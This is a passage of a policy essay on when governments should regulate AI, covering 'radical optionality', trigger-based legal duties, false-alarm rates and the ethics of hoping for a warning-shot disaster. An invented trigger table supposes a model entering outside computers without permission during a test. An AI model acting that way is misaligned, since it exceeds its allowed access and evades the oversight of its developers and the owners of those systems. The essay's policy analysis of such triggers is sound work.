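Waiting also has benefits, because officials learn more about the technology and can write better rules. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments have been very bad at predicting how technologies will develop, and that early rules tend to last even when they are wrong. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 imposed copying controls on digital recorders, but personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately. Winter and Bullock also blame excessive regulation for holding back nuclear power, which could have prevented many deaths from air pollution.

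A compute threshold could go out of date in the same way. An outdated threshold in a reporting rule would waste little more than staff time, but a licensing system with the wrong test could keep useful models off the market for years.

Waiting for a crisis also risks producing bad rules. Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to regulate harshly or incompetently once officials realise that AI is about to transform society. Wilkinson and colleagues find that crises often lead to new rules, but not reliably to good ones. Both teams recommend building expertise and institutions beforehand, although one expects a crisis to be necessary and the other wants to avoid strict rules for now.

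Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments would avoid heavy regulation in the short term but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. They would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models and write definitions that officials can update without a new statute. The proposal amounts to level 1 and parts of level 2 now, with the option of going further. The case for spending that much is less convincing than the rest. Governments can't quickly gain experienced evaluators by spending more, and a government that can see and stop more of what companies do can also abuse that power.

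They also defend their plan as politically realistic. In April 2026 they wrote that a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. They may have meant national laws, but the votes in Ohio and Maine that November, which no AI disaster had prompted, are still a reason not to treat today's political limits as fixed.

Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that governments should begin building an international AI agency now, because they consider the technology too important for a few companies or powerful countries to control. An agency with modest duties could be useful later, as the IAEA was after Chernobyl, but nobody could expect it to impose limits on the United States or China soon.

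### Duties that begin at a trigger

Advice to prepare now and regulate later leaves open when to regulate. Companies will nearly always be able to argue that the evidence isn't clear enough yet. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments define in advance the conditions that would activate their emergency powers, subject to democratic control. A legislature could do the same with ordinary duties by naming a capability or incident that would trigger them, deciding who confirms that it has occurred, and stating what companies must do from that day.

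In an invented example, a law might contain these steps.

| Trigger | Duty that begins | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A company plans a run above 10^26 FLOP | It notifies the regulator | 1 |
| A model enters outside computers without permission, even during a test | Outsiders audit the company's testing and internal use | 2 |
| Two evaluators chosen by the government find that a model can do most of a research team's work | The company needs permission to train a larger model | 3 |
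| The United States and China both confirm such a finding | They open talks on an inspection agreement drafted beforehand | A step towards 4 |

The main attraction of a law with a trigger is that an incident or a test result could bring oversight into force, which might otherwise take a disaster. If the duty begins automatically, opponents have to pass a new law to stop it, and the veto points that make American laws hard to pass would protect the rule. But sponsors would still need a majority to pass the original law, and a president who controlled the agency could discourage it from confirming that a trigger had been met.

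Companies would also have reasons to avoid or hide evidence that would trigger regulation. A developer might skip the test that would lead to a licensing requirement, or describe a break-in as a software fault. The law would therefore need compulsory tests, penalties for hiding incidents and protection for employees who report them. Barnett points to a harder problem, which is that researchers don't know how to translate a test score into a level of risk. Congress could set a trigger at 80% on some test and later discover that the dangerous models scored 60%.

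False alarms are the opposite problem. Suppose companies finish 20 frontier models in a year and one of them is dangerous. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would flag, on average, 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about two in three flags would be wrong. Unnecessary audits are tolerable at that rate, but an unnecessary halt could idle chips that cost millions of dollars a day. Weak evidence can therefore be enough to trigger mild duties, but a halt should require confirmation by a second, different test. Triggers seem most useful for levels 2 and 3. For level 4 they could at best start a negotiation, because no country's law can bind its rival.

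### The objection to hoping for harm

People who work on AI safety sometimes say they hope for a warning shot, by which some mean an event that kills people. Others in the field find this appalling. The work is meant to prevent such events, and it would be very hard to explain to victims' families that experts had seen the danger but thought the public wouldn't listen until somebody died.

A defender could answer that, whatever we feel about it, a smaller disaster is better than a catastrophe that kills everyone, if the first prevents the second. Russell attributes this ranking to the unnamed executive, and it is coherent. But it assumes that the smaller disaster would prevent the catastrophe. In the first illustration above, about four in five such events would do their damage without producing effective limits. Anyone who can influence events also has better choices than waiting for a disaster,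 above all the head of an AI company, who helps to create the danger. He might reasonably say that a company that stopped alone would only lose its investors, but he could still campaign openly for rules that bound his rivals too.

*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from If Anyone Builds It, criticises a milder form of the same attitude. It reports that Google's chief executive called the underlying risk "pretty high" but argued that humanity becomes more likely to rally as the risk rises. It also describes frequent meetings in Washington with officials who think the companies have their models under control. If companies and officials each expect the other to deal with the danger, neither has much reason to start.

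Hoping for a disaster can also affect how people behave. Campaigners might put less effort into preventing moderate harms, or exaggerate an ambiguous test result because they want it to be the warning they have been waiting for. Opponents would be quick to quote any campaigner who expressed such a hope. These problems don't apply to predicting that strict rules will need a disaster, or to having a bill ready in case one happens. Wilkinson and colleagues say explicitly that they do not regard crises as desirable. People who want a policy window can hope for one that opens without anyone getting hurt, as happened after the discovery of the ozone hole and the announcement of Mythos.
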